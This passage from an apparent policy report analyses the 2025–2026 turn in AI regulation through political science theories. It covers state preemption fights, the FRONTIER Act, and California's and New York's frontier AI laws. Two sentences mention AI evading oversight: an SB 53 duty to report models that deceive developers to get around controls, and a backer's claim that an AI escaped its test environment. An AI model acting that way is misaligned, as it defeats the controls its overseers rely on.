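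The finding about the competition frame is more useful for understanding 2025. The frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019, with no sign that lawmakers were following the public. The image of AI as a race with China was therefore spreading among lawmakers several years before it became dominant.

### The events of 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the order's reporting requirements for developers. Three days later he signed a new order that aimed "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, 2025).

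The next international AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The first summit, at Bletchley Park, had been about safety, while the French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed.

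In the same week, the European Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's institutions. A separate 2024 directive, which extends product liability to software, stayed in place.

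Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It postponed the bill in 2025 and had not introduced it by the end of that year. Press reports at the time attributed the delay partly to the government's wish to stay aligned with the United States.

R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, illustrates the change in Congress with two Senate hearings. In May 2023, Altman asked to be regulated at a Judiciary Committee hearing on rules for AI. In May 2025, he told a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Both the image and the venue had changed. The comparison is a little too simple, because R Street chose the two hearings to make a point, and the Senate had passed from Democratic to Republican control in between,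 which let Republicans choose the subjects and most of the witnesses.

The EU moved more slowly. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its AI part became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

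According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial guide to the amended law, the regulation postponed those rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also eased requirements for some types of business.

It did not repeal anything that already applied, and it added two prohibited practices. It also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties on general-purpose models, which include the EU's compute threshold, stayed on schedule (Pearce, 2026). The transparency rules that apply from August 2026, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content, also stayed on schedule.

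### Punctuation, party politics or backlash

These events could be a punctuation in the theory's sense. They could also result from a new party taking power, or from an ordinary backlash by companies and politicians against rules that have become expensive. These explanations differ on where policy should have changed and by how much.

The change of party explains the American events well, since Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and did so within hours of taking office. It explains events in Europe less well. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it negotiated the AI Act and when it proposed to delay parts of it, and in Britain, the same Labour government that had promised a bill postponed it. Elections may still have mattered indirectly, because the European Parliament moved to the right in June 2024 and European governments had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

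The Digital Omnibus looks more like a backlash. European companies had complained about the cost of the AI Act, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. In response, the EU gave them more time and simplified some duties, but it kept the structure of the law. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that moderate adjustments like this are rare. Supporters of the theory could fairly reply that it also predicts many small changes, and that a delay of 12 to 16 months is small, but then the Omnibus is evidence of stability rather than of a punctuation.

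The American reversal was large enough to count as a punctuation, but it did not follow the long period of stability that the theory predicts. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. No policy monopoly had formed around AI safety in that time, and reform had not been blocked for a decade, as it had been before the Social Security law of 1950. Because the policy was an executive order, a president could also revoke it without any build-up of pressure.

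The theory fits better over a longer period. Before ChatGPT, federal AI policy mostly involved agencies, researchers and companies, and innovation was the leading frame in most of the federal documents in Schiff's earlier study. In 2023, the image of AI as a danger brought in new participants and moved the issue to Congress and the White House. On this reading, 2023 was an attempted punctuation that did not produce a comprehensive federal law, and the older image returned in 2025.

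Even so, AI did not go back to being a quiet specialist subject. The number of state laws kept rising, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the federal order. Advocates of regulation who had lost in Washington turned to other venues, and their opponents responded by asking Congress to override state law. The theory describes this part of the story best, because it predicts that a fight that has ended in one venue will continue in another.

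The theory also helps explain how policy can change without a change in anyone's basic values. Most politicians want AI to be safe and profitable, and most American politicians also want to stay ahead of China. Jones argued that people struggle to weigh several aims at once, so a shift of attention from one to another can reverse a decision. This could describe many senators between 2023 and 2025. This explanation is harder to apply to Altman, whose company had commercial reasons to oppose an approval requirement once it seemed Congress might no longer insist on one.

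The turn toward competitiveness was mainly partisan in the United States and mainly a backlash in Europe. The shared image of AI as an economic and geopolitical race probably explains why the two shifts happened so close together. This explanation is uncertain, because American pressure on Europe would have produced much the same timing.

### Which measures survived

Punctuated equilibrium theory was not designed to predict what will happen to particular proposals. Baumgartner and colleagues say it "will not help us to make point-specific predictions". But it does suggest a rough rule that, if friction protects existing policy, measures that can be changed only when many actors agree should survive more often than measures that one office can cancel.

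The table applies this rule to the measures affected by the turn. The two rows on federal agencies come from *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), which compares the White House's 2024 instructions to agencies on their own use of AI with the version that replaced them in April 2025.

| Measure | Status before the turn | Who could change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the US government on large training runs | Binding | The president | Revoked |
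| Federal agencies' AI inventories, human oversight and appeals | Binding on agencies | The White House | Kept |
| Notice and opt-out for people affected by agencies' AI | Binding on agencies | The White House | Dropped |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Enacted | Commission, Parliament and member states | Kept on schedule |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Enacted, not yet applied | Commission, Parliament and member states | Delayed |
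| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed | The Commission | Withdrawn |
| British bill on the most powerful models | Promised | The government | Postponed |

The rule works fairly well. Both enacted EU measures survived, while four of the five measures that a single office could change were cancelled, dropped or postponed. But seven cases are too few to test the rule properly, and two of those four measures had never become law, so they were easier to abandon anyway.

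New organisations also lasted. The theory predicts this, because institutions that governments create during a burst of attention tend to outlast it. The American safety institute survived under a new name, and the Trump administration kept the chief AI officers that Biden had placed in each federal agency.

The policy image is a less reliable guide to policy, because people who share an image can draw opposite conclusions from it. From 2025, the Trump administration partly relaxed limits on selling chips to China. Supporters and opponents of the change both saw AI as a race with China, but supporters argued that selling American chips abroad would keep other countries dependent on American technology, while opponents wanted to deny China computing power.

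The instructions to federal agencies are the hardest case for punctuated equilibrium theory. Some provisions survived and others did not, although the venue, date and policy image were the same for all of them. Party politics explains a little more, since the inventories that survived date from December 2020, during Trump's first term. But Biden's officials added appeals, human review, notice and opt-out in 2024, so party politics does not explain why Trump's officials kept appeals and human review and removed notice and opt-out. Any explanation of that choice has to come from the provisions themselves, such as how much each would cost an agency or slow it down.

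## Advocacy coalition theory and the fight over state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws have asked Congress for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Punctuated equilibrium theory can explain why they went to another venue, but it explains little about who is on each side or why its members stay together. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith designed the advocacy coalition framework to answer those questions. The framework suits the preemption fight because many of the same people took part in several rounds between May 2025 and November 2026.

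### How the theory works

Like punctuated equilibrium theory, the framework starts from policy subsystems, but its subsystems include anyone who tries to influence policy on a given topic in a given territory. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) counts journalists, scientists and consultants as well as officials, companies and campaigners. Subsystems also nest and overlap. Frontier AI policy in California is part of American frontier AI policy, and both overlap with policy on child safety and civil rights.

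As in the other two theories, people have limited attention. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assumed that people cope by filtering information through their beliefs, which come in three tiers:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far governments should interfere in markets. They are the most stable.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole subsystem. An example is the belief that frontier AI is dangerous enough to need binding rules.
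- Secondary beliefs concern narrower questions, such as how many days a developer should have to report an incident.

The framework predicts that people will give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core beliefs.

An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a significant degree. Coordination is strong when allies write a joint plan and carry it out, and weak when they only exchange information or adjust their own plans to a common goal. Two organisations that hold the same views but never coordinate are not a coalition, and neither are two that work together on one bill for unrelated reasons. Researchers usually find one to five coalitions in a subsystem.

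Coalitions use six kinds of resources to compete: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. A dominant coalition controls most of these, especially legal authority.

Coalitions in conflict tend to overestimate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, because people remember losses better than gains. Sabatier and colleagues called this the "devil shift". It helps hold a coalition together, since its members come to think that doing nothing would be very harmful.

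### How policy changes, and when it should not

The framework separates minor change, which affects the secondary aspects of a policy, from major change, which affects its core. Four paths can lead to major change:

- External shock: something happens outside the subsystem, such as a national election.
- Internal shock: something happens inside it, such as a serious accident with a frontier model. People blame members of the subsystem more readily for these events.
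- Learning: experience or evidence changes what people believe in a lasting way. Opposing coalitions are most likely to learn from each other when conflict is moderate, good data exist and a respected professional forum brings them together.
- Negotiated agreement: opposing coalitions compromise. The most important condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present situation unacceptable and neither has another venue to try.

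None of these paths is sufficient, because a coalition still has to exploit the opportunity. Weible and Nohrstedt admit that the framework explains little about how coalitions do this.

Another hypothesis is that the core of a government programme should survive in a jurisdiction as long as the coalition that created it remains in power there, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes a change. If this is right, a company that dislikes a state AI law has two main options. It can help remove the law's supporters from office or lobby the federal government to override it.

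The framework remains popular. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, collect eleven recent case studies from around the world. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that the framework mostly describes how people form beliefs, that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial, and that few have much empirical confirmation. At least one hypothesis is fairly trivial, since the claim that members of a coalition agree on policy core beliefs is close to true by definition when researchers identify coalitions partly by those beliefs. The hypothesis about the survival of programmes could more easily turn out to be false, so it is a better test of the framework.

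### Maps of the AI coalitions

In a Maastricht University study, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author applied the framework to American AI policy under President Biden. They coded their material using both categories from the theory (deductive coding) and categories drawn from the material itself (inductive coding). One coalition they describe, the "innovation regulationists", had a libertarian outlook and wanted minimal regulation, while the other, the "ethical regulationists", wanted stricter controls. They conclude that the innovation regulationists succeeded in keeping regulation limited.

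*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, gives a more complicated picture of Europe. Lake analysed position papers that companies, charities, universities and public bodies sent to the European Commission during its 2020 consultation on AI, keeping 326 of the 440 papers after filtering by language and content. A program compared each sentence with hand-written rules for themes such as innovation, fundamental rights and human oversight, and gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. Only about 9% of sentences in a typical paper matched any rule.

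This produced a profile of each paper's emphasis. Lake sorted the profiles with k-means clustering, a method that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to the average of its group. The six groups emphasised:

- technical governance (the largest group)
- rights
- innovation and competitiveness
- a mixture of governance themes
- the practical concerns of industry
- safety in medicine and other regulated sectors

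Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry group, but the other groups were more mixed. NGOs wrote only 43.5% of the papers in the rights group.

The number six is somewhat arbitrary, because k-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, and five groups gave nearly the same structure. Lake also says that these are groups of similar documents, not alliances. They meet only half of the framework's definition of a coalition, because the method cannot detect coordination.

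Lake also found that beliefs about oversight and administrative duties matched the final AI Act more closely than broad values or strategic aims did. That would help explain why some ideas remain in a law after drafting, although any law contains more administrative language than a policy paper, regardless of who influenced it.

Neither map shows a division that was prominent among American and British researchers, between those worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and those worried about much more powerful future systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argued that the two groups could cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it. They thought such agreements were useful when a disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. They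 warned that if the two groups quarrelled in public, policymakers might start treating them as rival interest groups.

The three works disagree partly because they cover different places and years, and partly because they define sides differently. The Maastricht study puts everyone who wants stricter rules into one coalition, while Stix and Maas divide them into two communities with different aims. Lake's results suggest that an organisation's type is a poor guide to its beliefs, at least in Europe. For the preemption fight, the most important question is whether opponents of preemption shared policy core beliefs or had only an incompletely theorized agreement.

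### Whether the coalitions are settled enough

Weible and Nohrstedt recommend studying a subsystem for ten years or more, which leaves time to see the results of decisions, the political reactions to them and any learning. Under a separate hypothesis, allies and opponents stay much the same for about a decade. Frontier AI became a major political issue only in 2023, and three years is too short to tell a stable coalition from a temporary alliance.

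Some of the main participants have already changed their positions, as Altman did on licensing. The framework partly explains this, because it predicts that leaders of groups with material interests will change their positions more freely than leaders of cause-based groups. Advocacy groups have been more consistent than OpenAI. But if the companies with the most money and information can change sides in two years, a description of the coalitions will soon be out of date.

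### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate version made the moratorium a condition of certain federal broadband money.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, then abandoned the deal. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate approved it 99 to 1 on 1 July.

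The vote is weak evidence of what senators believed, since Cruz had promoted the moratorium and voted to remove it once it was going to lose. The moratorium's opponents also had different reasons for opposing it. Many governors wanted to protect the authority of the states, Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and AI safety groups worried about catastrophic risks. Their opposition looks more like the kind of agreement Stix and Maas described than an advocacy coalition, although it extended well beyond the researchers they had in mind.

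Blackburn's later position supports this reading. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a federal bill that would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. The bill also aims, according to its full title, to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos". This is consistent with her 2025 position that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections. Protecting users seems to have been part of her policy core, and the choice between state and federal rules secondary.

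### Trump's order and Colorado's law

Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed again. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

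A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The administration needed a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that, so the order was a threat rather than a change imposed by a higher jurisdiction.

The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. That law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start to June 2026, and in 2026 it repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one that relies more on disclosure.

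Colorado is a difficult case for the hypothesis that a programme's core survives while its founding coalition is in power. The core of the law was a duty to prevent discrimination, and it changed even though Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature throughout and no higher jurisdiction had forced the change.

One possible defence of the hypothesis is that federal threats had much the same effect as preemption. This is hard to reconcile with the timing, because Polis had asked for changes in 2024 and the legislature had delayed the law months before Trump's order. A second defence is that the law's supporters never really controlled the government, since the governor had doubts from the start. This is more convincing, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because no repeal can count against it if researchers question a coalition's control whenever its programme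 fails. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide who belongs to the coalition, and whether it is in power, before they know what happens to the law.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have survived so far, as the hypothesis predicts, but they are too new for this to be much evidence for it.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress became more willing in 2026 to offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. The table shows how the treatment of state laws changed from one proposal to the next.

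| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Signed |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Three-year preemption of laws on model development | Discussion draft; revised in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Preemption of rules on catastrophic risk | Introduced; revised in November |
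| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override of state AI laws | Under negotiation, with no published text that month |
| November 2026 | Updated FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI outline | Stronger state laws remain | Summary and outline only |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft with four colleagues. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use or deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft also provided for independent verification organisations,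 private bodies that would check developers' safety work.

In a guide to the draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gave examples of laws that would lose force, including a California law that requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also have replaced part of a California law on watermarks for AI-generated content with voluntary federal standards. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

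Industry, civil society and labour groups all criticised the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard in state law into a federal maximum. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal proposal so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

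Carson's group had started advertising in Massachusetts against a "ban on state AI legislation" earlier that week, before the draft was public. This could be the devil shift, because the draft left many kinds of state law alone. It could also be ordinary campaigning, or a reasonable fear that courts would interpret "development" broadly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask each side what it thinks its opponents want and compare the answers with what the opponents propose.

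Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of coverage. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish reports on those models and report safety incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. This definition would include a laboratory that spends heavily but has few customers.

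The third level would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Developers could challenge the orders in court.

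The preemption clause had become narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected minors and set rules for their own purchases. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, so the bill would have displaced these laws while making many of their requirements national. CSIS had suggested that the state experiments could serve as a model for federal legislation.

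The change divided the critics of the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge moved to support the bill because the narrower clause addressed its main concern, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, praised the new preemption and auditing provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. In its principles for federal law, however, the group accepts narrow preemption under certain conditions and wants the government to check developers itself until a market for private auditors exists.

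In the Senate, by contrast, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill with a duty of care for developers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium, publicly raised concerns, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected difficult talks over how far the legislation should go.

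On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would let states keep stronger laws, and so would another bill, SAFE AI, outlined the same day. Federal law would then set a minimum standard, as Carson had wanted in June, instead of a maximum.

### Shock, learning or bargaining

The framework offers several explanations for this gradual retreat from preemption. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act pointed to something like an internal shock. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quoted one backer who said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The incident may have won the bill some support, but most of the main provisions were already in the June draft, so it cannot explain them.

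Learning could also explain the redrafting. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, thanked researchers and civil society groups for improving the bill, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the revised text would be the same whether legislators narrowed a clause because critics had persuaded them or because they wanted the critics' support. Trahan had faced advertisements in her own state, so political pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. The framework defines learning as a lasting change of belief, which nobody can observe in a few months of redrafting.

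The November 2026 election was an external shock, and AI companies and investors had spent heavily on it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports one national framework over separate state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

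This money is some of the best evidence that each side coordinated, since allies had to agree on candidates and pay for campaigns together. It also shows that the leading developers do not form one bloc. The Maastricht study's two coalitions describe this part of the fight fairly well, as long as AI companies are not all assigned to the first one.

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. The result is weak evidence of which network spent its money better, because both supported candidates from both parties and voters had many other concerns. But it improved the bargaining position of Democrats who wanted to protect state laws. Trahan published the updated summary 16 days later, which is consistent with the election having influenced it. However, she and Obernolte had already narrowed the preemption clause in July, before the result was known.

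The pattern of concessions is harder to interpret. The framework predicts that coalitions will give up secondary beliefs first. Groups such as Public Knowledge fit this well, since they accepted some preemption in return for federal safety rules. Whether supporters of preemption fit depends on what they most wanted. If they most wanted a single national rulebook, the November proposals gave up a core aim. If they most wanted protection from the more burdensome state laws on how people use AI, they had already conceded most of it in June, because the discussion draft left such laws in place. The framework provides no independent way to decide between these readings, so a researcher could choose whichever one fits the prediction.

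Advocacy coalition theory's account of negotiated agreement is more useful, because it helps explain why Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. In this account, agreement depends on a hurting stalemate, which requires both sides to run out of other venues. Supporters of regulation could still pass laws in the states, and opponents could still turn to the White House and the courts, so neither side had to accept a compromise it disliked.

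The November proposals may make agreement even harder. Companies' main reason to accept federal duties was that one national law would replace many state laws. If stronger state laws remain in force, companies would have to comply with both federal and state rules and would have less reason to support a federal bill.

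## Cost to incumbent companies

The simplest of the five explanations is that an idea fails when it would cost the leading AI developers and large technology companies too much. California and New York are good places to test it, because legislators in both states rewrote strict bills into milder laws within about a year. The successive drafts show which clauses they removed and kept.

### Why a few companies can defeat a popular rule

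In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose an action would bring a whole group a gain of V and cost the member who takes it C. A member who would get a fraction F of the gain has a reason to act alone when F × V > C.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each and bring 40 million residents $10 each in benefits. The total benefits would be $400 million, four times the total cost, but the rule could still fail. Each company would have enough at stake to justify spending $1 million on lobbying, even if the other four did nothing. A $10 gain would hardly justify a resident spending an afternoon writing to legislators.

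James Q. Wilson built on this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for laws whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits are spread widely, because passing them usually takes a policy entrepreneur who can rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster. Most rules for frontier models fit this description. The theory predicts that such laws will be hard to enact, but not that they will always fail, since Wilson had seen many of them pass.

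Political scientists distinguish two sources of business power. Lobbying power comes from companies' actions, such as hiring lobbyists, donating to campaigns and supplying information. Structural power comes from a government's dependence on companies for jobs, investment and taxes. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials avoid policies that might drive investment away, even if no company has asked them to. Structural power is therefore hard to study, since it may leave no record of a meeting or payment.

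Pepper Culpepper added the role of public attention to the theory in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Culpepper found that managers usually got their way when voters paid little attention, because expertise and lobbying mattered most then. They won less often once an issue became prominent. If this holds for AI, companies should do better in obscure negotiations over amendments than in public fights over whole bills.

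### Four kinds of cost

A proposal can be expensive for a company in several ways:

- Paperwork is the staff time needed to write, publish and file documents.
- Delay is time lost before a release while competitors go ahead.
- Liability exposure is the risk of large fines or damages after something goes wrong.
- Loss of control over release means that a regulator, court or legal standard can stop a company from offering a model.

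Incident reporting requires mostly paperwork, although a report can also attract lawsuits and bad publicity. Whistleblower protection costs very little money, but it weakens a company's control over what outsiders learn. An audit takes staff time and gives an outsider access to confidential material. Liability is the hardest to budget for, because the harm might never happen or might run to billions of dollars.

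### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, which went to the same governor a year apart. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, plus some who fine-tune such models | Same compute threshold; main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
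| Safety plan | Detailed protocol before training, backed by a duty of reasonable care | Published framework describing the developer's own approach |
| Release | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the models it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
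| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; damages also available | Up to $1 million per violation |

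The largest difference is in liability. A liability law lets developers choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they prove inadequate. Under SB 1047, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety protocol with those of similar developers. If a model had cost $1 billion to train, the civil penalty could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

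SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for its main duties. But the fine covers a wider range of violations than SB 1047's percentage penalties, which were for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 also penalises a developer for failing to produce a required document or for breaking its own published framework, although the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

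SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a covered model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) within 72 hours. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the result as a system for documenting disasters after they happen.

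Both bills protected some whistleblowers who report dangers that are not illegal. Many existing whistleblower laws cover only violations of law, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking the law. The expert group that advised Governor Newsom made this point in its 2025 report, which the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

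More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Opponents included Google, OpenAI, Meta, venture capital firms and members of Congress. But after Wiener amended the bill in response to industry comments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk also gave it a lukewarm endorsement.

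The balance was very different for SB 53. The Assembly committee listed 56 supporters, five opponents and four trade groups that would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it and was the only leading AI developer on any list. These counts are rough because one advocacy group appears under three names and the committee warned that some organisations might not have updated their positions.

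Both bills had strong support in the legislature. The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, as the same committee's *SB 1047* (2024) records, and SB 53 by 37 to 0. Their outcomes differed because the governor was willing to sign only SB 53.

Near the start of his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he endorsed safety protocols and enforceable penalties.

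SB 53 does not resolve the main objection in Newsom's veto message. It keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply to even fewer developers. The veto message is therefore a poor guide to what he would later sign, compared with the removal of the most expensive clauses. His remark about the 32 companies is consistent with Lindblom's argument about structural power. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same connection when it thanked him for the veto, warning that the bill had put the state's place as a global hub of innovation at risk (CalChamber).

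But more than cost changed between the two bills. Newsom had asked for a policy based on evidence, and on the day of the veto he announced a group of experts to advise the state. The group's June 2025 report discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, which gave him a reason to sign a bill that drew on it. He had also accepted in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did not act. By September 2025 Congress had still not acted, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order. More developers had also published safety frameworks by then, which made SB 53's central duty familiar.

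Because all of this happened in the same year, comparing the two bills can't establish that lower cost won the governor's signature. The late changes to SB 53 are easier to explain. In the final weeks, legislators dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower section. The Assembly committee says they made these changes "to address opposition concerns". It also says the audit requirement had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation, so industry opposition can explain its removal but the experts' report can't.

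### What New York removed

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process in two stages. The table compares three versions: the bill published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); the version legislators passed in June 2025, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) summarises; and the rewritten law in the State Senate's *S. 8828*. The penalties listed for the June version come from the San Francisco Public Press.

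| Clause | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Annual audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None |
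| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with a narrower definition |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

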